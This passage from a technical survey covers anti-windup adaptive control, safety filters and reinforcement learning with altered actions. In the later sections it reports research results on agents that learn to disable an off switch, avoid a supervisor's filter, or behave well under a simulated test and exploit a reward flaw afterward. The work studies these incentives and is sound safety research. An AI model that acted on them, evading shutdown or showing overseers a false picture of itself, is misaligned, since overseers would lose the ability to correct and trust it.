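Controllers that work in discrete time steps can often do without the correction. In Kárason's discrete version, the controller uses its current parameters to compute the input that would have produced each observed change of state, then compares it with the input the actuator delivered. If the parameters are correct, the two match even when the actuator is saturated. If the controller used its command in the comparison instead, a command of 2 and a delivered input of 1 would produce an error of 1 and make correct parameters wrong. Saturation therefore harms learning here only if the controller records the proposed action instead of the executed one.

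Later work extended the augmented error to more realistic machines. Schwager and Annaswamy covered systems with several inputs. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) also covered limits on actuator speed, the kind involved in the Gripen crash. It uses extra gains that start at zero and change only once the actuator reaches a limit.

### Slowing the reference model

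Eric Johnson and Anthony Calise introduced pseudo-control hedging in 2000. The pseudo-control is the acceleration that the controller asks for, before it works out the actuator positions. Hedging subtracts the undelivered part of that acceleration from the reference model. Çimen, Storrer and Fichter (2026), in *A Reference Model Architecture with Pseudo Control Hedging for Actuator Saturation*, give a first-order form, which in the notation used here is

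$$\frac{dx_m}{dt} = a_m x_m + b_m r - \hat b\,(v - u),$$

where $\hat b$ is the designer's estimate of $b$. In the worked example with $\hat b = 1$, the reference model becomes $dx_m/dt = -x_m + 2 - 1$. It climbs to 1 along with the system, so the tracking error is zero and the gains do not move. The shortfall now shows only in a comparison with the original target, since the reference model has given up on reaching it.

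Johnson and Kannan, in *Adaptive Flight Control for an Autonomous Unmanned Helicopter* (2002), applied hedging to a controller with a small neural network that learns in flight to correct errors in the designer's model of the helicopter. Hedging removes the commands from the equation for the tracking error, leaving only the model's error at the positions the actuators actually reached. The network can therefore keep learning even while another source overrides the command entirely. The controller must know or estimate the actuator positions, though according to *Neural network adaptive control of systems with input saturation* (2001), the adaptation can also correct for errors in those estimates.

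Johnson and Kannan prove that the tracking error and the network's weights end up within fixed bounds if they start within a limited region. The designer's model must also have the right sign for the effect of each control, and for a system with one input it must assume more than half the true effect. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the hedged reference model stays bounded. The unstable system $dx/dt = x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$ shows why. If the state starts at 1.1, it diverges whatever the input. With ideal gains and perfect hedging, the reference model diverges at the same rate, so the tracking error is zero throughout.

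The team tested the method on a Yamaha R-Max helicopter, both in simulation and in flight. In simulation, the helicopter circled at 10 feet per second while turning once about its own axis per lap, and after about 80 seconds of learning it tracked the path to within 2 feet. In flight, the team commanded a 100-foot change of position, and the helicopter moved at a near-constant speed because the reference model limited it to 10 feet per second. These tests show that a hedged learning controller can fly a helicopter, but the team ran no comparison with hedging switched off, so the tests don't measure its benefit.

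Çimen and colleagues did make that comparison, with fixed-gain controllers. They simulated an aircraft with eight propellers going from hover to a commanded 21 meters per second. With their version of hedging, the aircraft followed its reference more closely and its pitch oscillated less than without hedging. Some of the closer tracking is expected, because hedging moves the reference toward what the aircraft can do. The steadier pitch is better evidence of a real improvement. They also note that hedging cannot prevent saturation, because it acts only after saturation has begun.

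### Keeping the command below the limit

Positive µ-modification tries to keep the command from reaching the limit at all. Lavretsky and Hovakimyan, in *Positive µ-modification for Stable Adaptation in the Presence of Input Constraints* (2004), set a working limit $u_\delta$ slightly below the real one. If the ordinary adaptive command $v_{\text{lin}}$ exceeds the working limit, the controller shrinks the excess by a factor of $1 + \mu$:

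$$v = u_\delta + \frac{v_{\text{lin}} - u_\delta}{1 + \mu} \qquad \text{for } v_{\text{lin}} > u_\delta.$$

Suppose the real limit is 1, the working limit is 0.8 and the ordinary command is 2. The command becomes exactly 1 with $\mu = 5$ and 0.91 with $\mu = 10$. The reference model also receives a correction for the missing input, $u - v_{\text{lin}}$, multiplied by a gain that the controller learns. Setting $\mu = 10$ would leave the gains at their ideal values, but the system would settle at 0.91 instead of the 1 it could have reached.

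The proof shows that if $\mu$ is large enough, the tracking error goes to zero and the command never saturates. The required $\mu$ depends on the gain errors, so the designer needs an upper bound on them in advance. The tracking error is measured against the altered reference model, and a larger $\mu$ can alter that model more. When Lavretsky and Hovakimyan simulated the unstable system $dx/dt = 0.5x + 2u$ with a limit of 0.47, large values of $\mu$ eliminated saturation but moved the reference model further from the original. A journal paper, *Stable adaptation in the presence of input constraints* (2007), followed.

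### Where the guarantees end

If a system is stable on its own, a bounded input keeps its state bounded. The proof then only needs to show that the gains stay bounded, and the result is global, meaning that it holds from any starting point. For an unstable system, every result is local. *Adaptive-control in the presence of saturation nonlinearity* (1997) makes the same distinction for both continuous and discrete time, but its global result also requires the system to be minimum phase. Roughly, this means that the system's internal states stay bounded while a controller holds its output at zero.

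| Method | What it corrects | What the designer needs | Stable system | Unstable system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented error (Kárason and Annaswamy) | The error used for learning | Delivered input, sign of $b$; for unstable systems, a bound on the ideal gains | All signals bounded from any start | Bounded from a limited set of starts |
| Hedging (Johnson and Kannan) | The reference model | Actuator positions, a rough model of their effect, bounds on the ideal weights | Bounded from a limited set of starts, if the reference model stays bounded | The same |
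| µ-modification (Lavretsky and Hovakimyan) | The reference model and the command | The actuator's limit, sign of $b$, bounds on the gain errors | Error to the altered model vanishes from any start | Vanishes from a limited set of starts |

For the one-state unstable system, Kárason's theorem requires the starting state to satisfy $|x| < b\,u_{\max}/|a|$. This is the recoverable region from the previous section, so no method could relax the condition. His simulation used $dx/dt = x + u$ with an input limit of 10 and gains that started 10% off. From a state of −9.9, the tracking error decayed to zero for all four targets he tried. From −10.01, just outside this region, the system was unstable.

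The theorem also limits the target and the initial gain errors. Some limit on the initial gain errors is unavoidable because learning takes time. Suppose $dx/dt = x + u$, with $|u| \le 1$, starts at $x = 0.01$ with a gain of $+200$ instead of the ideal $-2$. The actuator pushes at full strength in the wrong direction, and the state leaves the recoverable region after 0.68 seconds unless the controller corrects the gain's sign first. But the exact bounds in the proofs may be too strict. In Kárason's simulations of a second-order system, runs that started outside the bounds were still stable, though with a square-wave target the input kept saturating and the error never died out.

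In adaptive control, $a$ and $b$ are unknown, so the exact edges of the recoverable region are unknown too. Tandale and Valasek, in *Adaptive Dynamic Inversion Control of a Linear Scalar Plant*, call these edges "points of no return" and add a switching rule to keep the state between them.

### Models learned from feedback data

All of these methods need at least the correct sign of an action's effect. A controller or filter that learns this effect from data can get it wrong for a reason unrelated to saturation. Suppose a system moves in steps, $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$, and the data come from a controller that applies $u_t = -K x_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is random variation. Then

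$$x_{t+1} = (a - bK)\,x_t + b\,w_t.$$

If $w_t$ is zero, the data determine only $a - bK$. With $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $K = 0.5$, the state halves at every step. A model with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, in which actions do nothing, fits these data perfectly, and so does one with $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, in which actions have the opposite of their true effect. Separating the effect of the action from that of the state requires the independent variation $w_t$, which engineers call excitation.

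Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found this error inside a safety filter. The filter maps each proposed action to the nearest one that its model predicts is safe. This Koopman model expands the state into a longer list of features whose dynamics are roughly linear. A safety margin, set on held-out data, should cover the model's prediction error on 95% of steps.

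The data for the original models came from a trained policy flying simulated quadrotors with small random changes added to its actions. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for the actions overall, so only about 3% of the variance in the actions was independent of the state. The models' estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate has the wrong sign, so a filter that used it to stop a descent would reduce that motor's thrust.

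An ordinary check on fresh flights by the policy that had collected the data did not reveal the problem, because the margin covered 94 to 96% of steps. Coverage fell as low as 3% on policies trained later by reinforcement learning, and was generally lower for policies whose actions differed more from the original policy's.

Kushwaha and Biron then changed one thing at a time. Raising the random variation from 0.02 to 0.3 brought the motor errors to between −25% and +12%. Keeping the bad model and recomputing the margin on a new policy's flights restored coverage, but the margins grew 5 to 13 times larger and left the filter too little room to act. After they rebuilt all the quadrotor models with stronger excitation, median coverage on trained policies was between 0.88 and 0.96. Median coverage was only 0.64 and 0.53 on two simulated walking and running robots. They attribute this to the model,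 which cannot represent contact with the ground.

Weak excitation caused this failure of the filter's model. Recording the executed action would not have prevented it, since the example above fails even with a perfect record. Low coverage does not make every flight unsafe, because a prediction error matters only when the system is close enough to a constraint for the margin to make a difference.

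### Multipliers that wind up

Some learning algorithms contain their own integrator. In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy must keep its average cost, such as a rate of collisions, below a set limit. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

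Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, a variant of PPO, adjust the multiplier with a PID controller. After each batch of experience, the algorithm compares the average cost with its limit to get an error $e_k$, adds this to a running sum $I_k$, and updates

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \text{clip}\left(\lambda_k + K_P e_k + K_I I_k + K_D(e_k - e_{k-1}),\ 0,\ 50\right).$$

The clip limits $\lambda$ but not the running sum. If $K_I = 0.1$, the other two terms are ignored, and the cost exceeds its limit by 1 for 100 batches, the multiplier reaches 50 after 32 batches, while the sum climbs to 100. If the cost then falls to 0.5 below its limit, the sum takes 200 batches to return to zero. $\lambda$ stays at 50 throughout, so the policy would keep training under the maximum penalty long after it had met the constraint.

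BCPPO guards against this with a form of conditional integration. If the update would carry $\lambda$ past either end of its range and the error would push it further out, the algorithm leaves the stored sum unchanged. In the example, the sum stops at 31, so $\lambda$ would come off its maximum after at most 62 batches. Another rule clips the stored sum when the error reverses, which can shorten the delay. BCPPO needs no sensor to detect saturation because the algorithm itself limits $\lambda$.

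The rule guarantees very little beyond the fact that the sum cannot grow outward while the multiplier is clipped. The paper's main theoretical results concern a different part of the method, a penalty for disagreement among several cost critics. One result is that this penalty is a fixed multiple of the critics' spread. Hou and colleagues state that their supporting results do not establish convergence or safety. In their 175 training runs, no rival method had both a higher average return and a lower average cost in the worst cases on any task. However, the methods differ in too many ways for that comparison to show what the anti-windup rule contributed.

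## Which behavior each learning algorithm settles on

If an adaptive controller's learning rule assumes every command is carried out as issued, the controller can learn bad gains when its commands reach a limit. For reinforcement learning with altered actions, there are theorems about where training ends up when there are finitely many states and actions. The outcome depends on which action the algorithm records and what it assumes about the next action.

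### Learning under interruptions

The theory began with *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important and earns a larger reward, but half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside, although the person never meant to teach it that.

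Orseau and Armstrong's answer is to model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state $s$ the robot then acts according to

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \left(1 - \theta_t I(s)\right)\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is its own policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the substitute, $I(s)$ is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is a cap that rises toward 1 during training. They call a learner safely interruptible if it still converges to the policy that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. They prove that a standard algorithm called Q-learning has this property. Another, Sarsa, lacks it but gains it after a small change. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn side by side.

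### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt generalized this from interruptions to almost any filter. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of the learning loop, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. To this they add one function,

$$P_A(\bar a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that $\bar a$ is the executed action when the policy is $\pi$ and the state is $s$. Without a filter it equals $\pi(\bar a \mid s)$.

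The function takes the whole policy as its input, so it can describe a supervisor who checks how the policy would act elsewhere before allowing an action. It also covers fixed constraints, damaged actuators and random exploration. The policy receives no signal that the filter has changed its action. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this explicit by redrawing Langlois and Everitt's diagram with no arrow from the modification to the decision.

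A two-state example, adapted from Orseau and Armstrong, shows how learners differ. A robot inside a warehouse can stay in for a reward of 0.9 or go out for a reward of 1. Outside, it can work for a reward of 1 or wait for 0, and either choice takes it back inside. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$ and no filter, going out and working earns 1 at every step, for a return of 2, while always staying in gives a return of 1.8.

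Now add a filter that makes the robot wait half the time when it is outside, whatever it proposes. The return from going out and working satisfies

$$V_{\text{in}} = 1 + 0.5\,V_{\text{out}}, \qquad V_{\text{out}} = 0.5 + 0.5\,V_{\text{in}},$$

which gives $V_{\text{in}} \approx 1.67$. With the filter on, the robot does better to stay in.

### Four learners, three outcomes

Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return after action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the entry for the executed action toward a target $y$ at a learning rate $\eta$:

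$$Q(s,\bar a) \leftarrow Q(s,\bar a) + \eta\left[y - Q(s,\bar a)\right].$$

Q-learning computes its target from the best entry for the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b).$$

Q-learning computes values as if the best action will go through once the policy proposes it. The filter affects which entries the algorithm updates and how often, but not the values they approach. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the unfiltered process. In the example, it learns a value of 2 for going out and 1.9 for staying in first, so the robot goes out, but it earns only 1.67.

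Sarsa uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. With a filter, that action could be either the one the policy proposes or the one the filter lets through, so Langlois and Everitt study both. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the policy:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

As exploration fades, the policy's own action becomes the highest-valued one in the table, so Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa changes Sarsa in the same way Orseau and Armstrong did to make it safely interruptible.

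Empirical Sarsa uses the next executed action:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \bar a'), \qquad \bar a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s').$$

In the example, being outside is now worth 1.4 on average, since half the visits end in waiting. Going out is therefore worth 1.7 and staying in 1.8, so the robot stays in. But the table still gives working a value of 1.9, which is correct only when the filter lets the robot work. If there were also a light job outside that paid 0.6 and that the filter never blocked, proposing it would return 1.5 and proposing full work only 1.4. Empirical Sarsa would still propose full work, because it accounts for the filter at future steps but not at the current one.

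Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a problem with one decision state, $\gamma = 0.9$ and three actions. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. The filter intervenes only if the policy proposes action 3 with probability 1, in which case it executes action 2 instead. For any other mix of actions 1 and 3, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the policy should always choose it. Once it does, the value of action 3 falls to −0.8 and action 1 becomes best, so no policy is optimal under the values it produces.

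Evolution strategies use no table. They run many slightly different policies, compare their total rewards and shift the parameters toward the better ones. The filter is on during these runs, so the rewards include its effects. In the example, this favors staying in, and it also favors the light job if some episodes start outside. Langlois and Everitt show that a policy maximizes this total reward exactly when it is optimal for the filtered process, though in practice the search can get stuck at a local optimum. The search doesn't use a record of individual actions, so it makes no difference whether proposed or executed actions are recorded.

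### Changing the state or changing the policy

The warehouse example contains both forms of evasion. Langlois and Everitt call a preference for staying in, away from the filter, an adversarial state incentive, a term that would also cover disabling an off switch in advance. They call a preference for the light job, which the filter lets through, an adversarial policy incentive. This second term also covers a policy whose internal structure training has shaped to look harmless to an inspector.

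These incentives are derived from a causal diagram. An incentive requires two paths from the filter to the same reward, one that passes through the choice of policy and one that doesn't. There can be a policy incentive if the paths meet at the current action, and a state incentive if they meet at a later state.

Direct reward maximization allows both incentives, Empirical Sarsa allows only the state incentive, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa allow neither. "Adversarial" here describes what the objective rewards and does not imply that the learner has a plan. A drawback of having neither incentive is that the learner will not avoid damage to its own actuators.

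### The gridworld tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small tasks that call for opposite responses. In the off-switch task, the shorter route to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer route disables this mechanism, but a well-behaved agent does not press it. In the whisky task, a flask on the way to the goal gives 5 points, but an agent that drinks it then acts at random most of the time and struggles to reach the goal, which is worth 50. A well-behaved agent avoids the flask.

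Leike and colleagues trained two deep learning algorithms, Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, and A2C, an on-policy method. They ran each with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow left the button alone, while A2C learned to press it. Rainbow also drank the whisky, but learned to avoid it when trained with Sarsa's update rule. Rainbow's result may depend on seemingly minor settings. When its targets covered three steps of experience instead of one, it also quickly learned to avoid the whisky, probably because the longer targets included some of the random actions that followed.

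Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt tested this with the four learners above, on a smaller whisky grid where the random moves tended to lead away from the goal. Virtual Sarsa learns on-policy but behaved like off-policy Q-learning, so the explanation fails. The table-based learners behave differently because they assume different next actions in their update targets.

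| Learner | Next action assumed in the target | Two-state example | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one in the table | Goes out | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The proposed one | Goes out | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The executed one | Stays in | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None | Stays in | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved correctly on both tasks. Each either accounts for changes to its future actions or ignores them, and the tasks do not indicate which changes it should ignore. The results match the theory, although individual Virtual Sarsa runs on the off-switch task alternated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt suspect this was caused by the fixed learning rate they used there.

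Langlois and Everitt also built a task in which a supervisor first tests the policy in a simulation and blocks it in the real task if the test reveals that it exploits a flaw in the reward. Each algorithm's outcome was the same in all 100 of its runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw during the test, so the supervisor kept blocking them. Empirical Sarsa learned to work in the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the test and exploited the flaw afterward. That policy received the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable because their behavior reveals the flaw to the supervisor.

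These theorems do not cover policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In a small additional test, three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the filter favored whichever action the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies took advantage of this and averaged 0.55, while the three table-based methods averaged −0.46. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, averaged −0.54 and settled on a different mix of actions from the others. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of REINFORCE's behavior to future work.

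### Recording the proposed action instead

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa hold only if the algorithm records the executed action. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code to do this, so that when the interruption mechanism replaced a move left with a move up, the update used "up". Without that change, they would not have found that Rainbow ignores interruptions.

If the algorithm records only the proposed action, the filter becomes part of the environment. In the two-state example, a robot that proposes to work outside now sees a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, just as if the job itself were unreliable. Q-learning averages these outcomes into the entry for working:

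$$Q(\text{out}, \text{work}) = 0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 1.8 = 1.4.$$

The last term is the discounted value of being back inside. Going out is therefore worth $1 + 0.5 \cdot 1.4 = 1.7$, and the robot stays in because that is worth 1.8.

| Q-learning in the two-state example | Executed action recorded | Proposed action recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying in | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Value of going out | 2.0 | 1.7 |
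| Value of working outside | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Value of waiting outside | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Learned choice inside | Go out | Stay in |
| Actual return with the filter | 1.67 | 1.8 |
| Actual return without the filter | 2.0 | 1.8 |

While the filter is on, the robot that records executed actions has the more accurate record but makes the less accurate forecast. It predicts 2 from going out and gets 1.67. It attributes each result to the right action, but its learning target is calculated as if the next action will go through. The robot that records proposed actions forecasts correctly with the filter on, but misses the better plan if someone removes the filter. In this example, the two records lead to different behavior only if the filter intervenes more than 30% of the time, because below that rate going out is the better choice even with the filter.

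The differences between the four learners largely disappear when they record the proposed actions. The filtered system is then an ordinary decision process, and the learners' objectives agree on what is optimal. This holds only if the filter's response depends only on the state and the proposed action. If a supervisor inspects the policy's behavior in other states, the system is no longer an ordinary decision process, whichever action the algorithm records.

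Q-learning should therefore record executed actions if people want to remove the filter after training and have the policy act as if it had never existed. If the filter will stay, recording proposed actions gives the higher return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises training the critic on the executed action, but most of the methods in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues record the proposed one. The finding that Q-learning ignores its filter therefore does not apply to most of these methods.

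### Actions that the filter always blocks

Q-learning's convergence theorem also requires the system to execute every action in every state repeatedly. A strict filter prevents this. If the filter in the example always replaces working with waiting, and the algorithm records executed actions, the entry for working outside never changes from its starting value.

If that value is 0, waiting soon looks better and the robot learns to stay in, so no harm follows. If it is 10, going out appears to be worth $1 + 0.5 \cdot 10 = 6$. The robot then keeps going out and proposing work that the filter always blocks, and its return is 1.33 instead of 1.8. The robot could continue this way forever, because the record contains nothing about the blocked proposal. Recording the proposed action would correct the entry to 0.9.

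Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting interruptions fail at random. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, a requested interruption fails with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th visit to a state, which is one time in ten at the hundredth visit and one in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. These failure rates may be acceptable when an interruption keeps a robot from getting wet, but probably not when a filter prevents crashes.

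Other designs deal with blocked actions directly. *RECREG* (2026) sets the value of any action that its filter classifies as unsafe to zero. It proves that Q-learning then converges to the best safe values, again if training visits every state-action pair infinitely often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) updates the policy with the reward of the executed action and requires the filter to remain active after learning.

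### What a permissive filter costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that stays in place need not lower the best return that training can reach. The system must never enter a failure state, and the safe set is the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. This set plays the same role as the recoverable region of an unstable system. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the set.

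Their "perfect" filter $\phi(s,a)$ passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The replacement doesn't have to be the closest. The proof compares two ways to compute the best value of a state:

$$\max_{a \in A}\left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\} = \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{ r(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\}.$$

On the left, the policy may propose any action and the filter executes $\phi(s,a)$. On the right, the policy may choose only safe actions. The same actions can be executed on both sides, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged and never executes an unsafe one, so the optimal values are equal. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered process, then running it with the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never fails.

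The proof depends on the filter being permissive. Suppose the filter in the warehouse always prevents work outside. If that work is dangerous, the best safe return is 1.8, and the filter doesn't lower it. If the work is harmless, the filter lowers the best return from 2 to 1.8. A filter that intervenes at random half the time is imperfect in both cases, because it lets through some of the work when it is dangerous and blocks some of it when it is harmless.

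The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. The learner records the actions it proposes. Training reaches the optimum only if the algorithm converges in ordinary decision processes and its conditions on learning rates and exploration still hold with the filter on.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, using a small car driven by two wheels. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. They trained SAC with two filters. The look-ahead filter simulated up to 100 steps to check that a fallback policy could still bring the car to a safe stop. The other used a learned estimate of whether a state was safe.

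Each method had five runs, lasting 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. Runs with the look-ahead filter had no safety violations. Those with the learned estimate had some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO, a method that limits average cost. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of both baselines. On the circle task, the look-ahead filter also led to faster learning and a clearly higher return.

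These results fit the theorem but do not test it closely. Oh and colleagues describe their filters as approximations, and the look-ahead filter could block a safe action because the fallback policy cannot stop the car within 100 steps. The theorem also does not predict the higher return on the circle task. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning there by removing unproductive exploration near the wall. The comparison with CPO is weaker than the one with SAC, because CPO's network had layers of 64 units instead of 256. The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training, not that of the fallback policy, which was trained separately for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as long.

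The theorem is asymptotic and describes the end of successful training. It gives no rate of convergence, so a filter could still slow learning, and Oh and colleagues leave open whether it does. The theorem also doesn't show that a large neural network will reach the optimum.

The theorem also does not determine what the policy proposes. When the filter always blocks work outside, proposing to work and proposing to wait are both worth 0.9, so an optimal policy may propose the blocked action every time. Whether training moves the policy toward such proposals depends on the gradients, which can be biased or vanish beyond the limit.

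## What clipping and projection do to the learning signal

When a policy samples its actions from a Gaussian distribution and a filter clips them, a short calculation gives the exact gradient, including its magnitude beyond the clipping limit.

### The gradient beyond the limit

A Gaussian policy outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and proposes $a = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number. Consider a single state in which the filter clips proposals to the range from $\ell$ to $h$ and the reward is a function $f$ of the executed action. The expected reward is

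$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{clip}(\mu + \sigma z,\ \ell,\ h))\right].$$

A small increase in $\mu$ shifts every proposal up by the same amount. If a proposal lies inside the limits, the executed action shifts with it. If it lies outside, the executed action stays at the limit and the reward doesn't change. Only proposals inside the limits contribute to the gradient:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\ell < a < h}\, f'(a)\right],$$

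where $\mathbf{1}_{\ell < a < h}$ equals 1 if the proposal is inside the limits and 0 otherwise.

Now let the limits be −1 and 1, the standard deviation 0.5, and the reward the executed action itself. Then $f' = 1$, and the gradient is the probability that a proposal lands inside the limits:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu} = \Phi\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-1-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

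| Mean | Average executed action | Gradient | Updates to move down by 1 after the reward reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.023 | 110 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.00003 | 40,000 |

For the last column, the reward changes to minus the executed action, so the best action is now −1. Each update moves the mean by 0.1 times the exact gradient. The mean moves quickly from 1 but hardly at all from 3.

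Before the reversal, the gradient is positive everywhere, so while the policy explores, it always gains by moving its mean further out. With the mean at 1, half the proposals fall short of the limit and the average executed action is 0.80. Moving the mean to 2 raises the average to 0.996. This benefit disappears if an operator later turns off the random exploration and uses the mean itself, because both policies then execute exactly 1.

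### Action windup

Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) named this drift action windup in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, where they trained a policy to guide a space shuttle through reentry. In their account, the policy keeps receiving good rewards at the limit, so training pushes its mean up to the limit and well past it. Once proposals inside the limits become rare enough, the policy has in effect stopped exploring. They compare this with integrator windup, which is a good match for the cause but less so for the speed.

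| | Integrator | Mean of a clipped Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| What accumulates | Tracking error, over seconds of operation | Gradient updates, over the course of training |
| Why it grows at the limit | A larger command cannot reduce the error | Some proposals still fall short of the limit |
| Speed of growth | Proportional to the error | Falls steeply with distance from the limit |
| Signal after a reversal | The full error, with the opposite sign | A gradient as weak as the one before the reversal |
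| Correction | Delivered minus commanded input, fed back to the integral | A penalty on the distance past the limit |

An integrator winds up quickly, but it also unwinds, because it still receives the error while the actuator is at its limit. The policy's mean action instead drifts outward more and more slowly, and may then have no usable learning signal to bring it back.

With exact gradients and a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean would need about 40,000 updates to move from 2 to 3. Yet Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*, report means of 3 to 5 on a standard simulated running task with a limit of 1. A wider distribution can explain part of this, because the gradient depends on how many standard deviations the mean is past the limit. With $\sigma = 1$, the gradient at a mean of 3 is still 0.023, and the mean moves from 1 to 3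 in about 220 updates.

The reward also pushes the standard deviation down, since

$$\frac{dJ}{d\sigma} = \varphi\left(\frac{-1-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \varphi\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. At mean 3 with $\sigma = 1$ this is −0.054, more than twice as strong as the push on the mean. A policy can therefore drift outward while its distribution is wide and lose its way back when the distribution narrows. If $\sigma$ falls to 0.5, the gradient on the mean drops from 0.023 to 0.00003.

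Random errors in the gradient estimate also move the mean. If the reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single proposal when the mean is 3 adds noise of about 0.2 to the update, thousands of times the exact gradient. This noise is as likely to move the mean inward as outward, and the exact gradient is too small to counteract it.

In the formula above, the steady outward push comes from proposals inside the limits, which receive less reward. Proposals beyond the limits contribute nothing to the expected gradient. The formula therefore does not support Lee and colleagues' further explanation for steady drift, which is that the policy keeps shifting outward because it treats clipped proposals as new actions and the shift as exploration.

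The example also treats the mean as an independent parameter. In a network, the same parameters set the mean in many states, so training in one state can move the mean outward or back in another.

### Recording the wrong action

A learner cannot compute the exact gradient, because it does not know $f$. It averages over samples instead, and for a Gaussian policy each sample contributes

$$f(\bar a)\,\nabla_\mu \log \pi(a) = f(\bar a)\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

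The reward comes from the executed action $\bar a$, but the log-probability uses the proposed action $a$. This looks like a credit error, since the learner pairs a proposal of 3 with the reward for 1. Integration by parts shows that the average is nevertheless correct:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{clip}(a))\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{da} f(\text{clip}(a))\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\ell<a<h}\, f'(a)\right].$$

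Recording the proposed action causes no bias, even if the learner never receives the executed one. Fujita and Maeda (2018) prove this in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* for returns over many steps and for most common policy distributions. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reaches the same conclusion by treating clipping as part of the environment.

Replacing $a$ by $\bar a$ in the log-probability does cause bias. At mean 3 almost every executed action is 1, so with a constant reward of 1 the expected update is

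$$1 \cdot \frac{1 - 3}{0.25} = -8.$$

The true gradient is zero for a constant reward and 0.00003 for the reward in the example. The update of −8 pulls the mean back toward the limit, but its sign depends on the reward. If the reward reverses so that the limit earns −1, the expected update becomes +8 and pushes the mean further out when it should move back.

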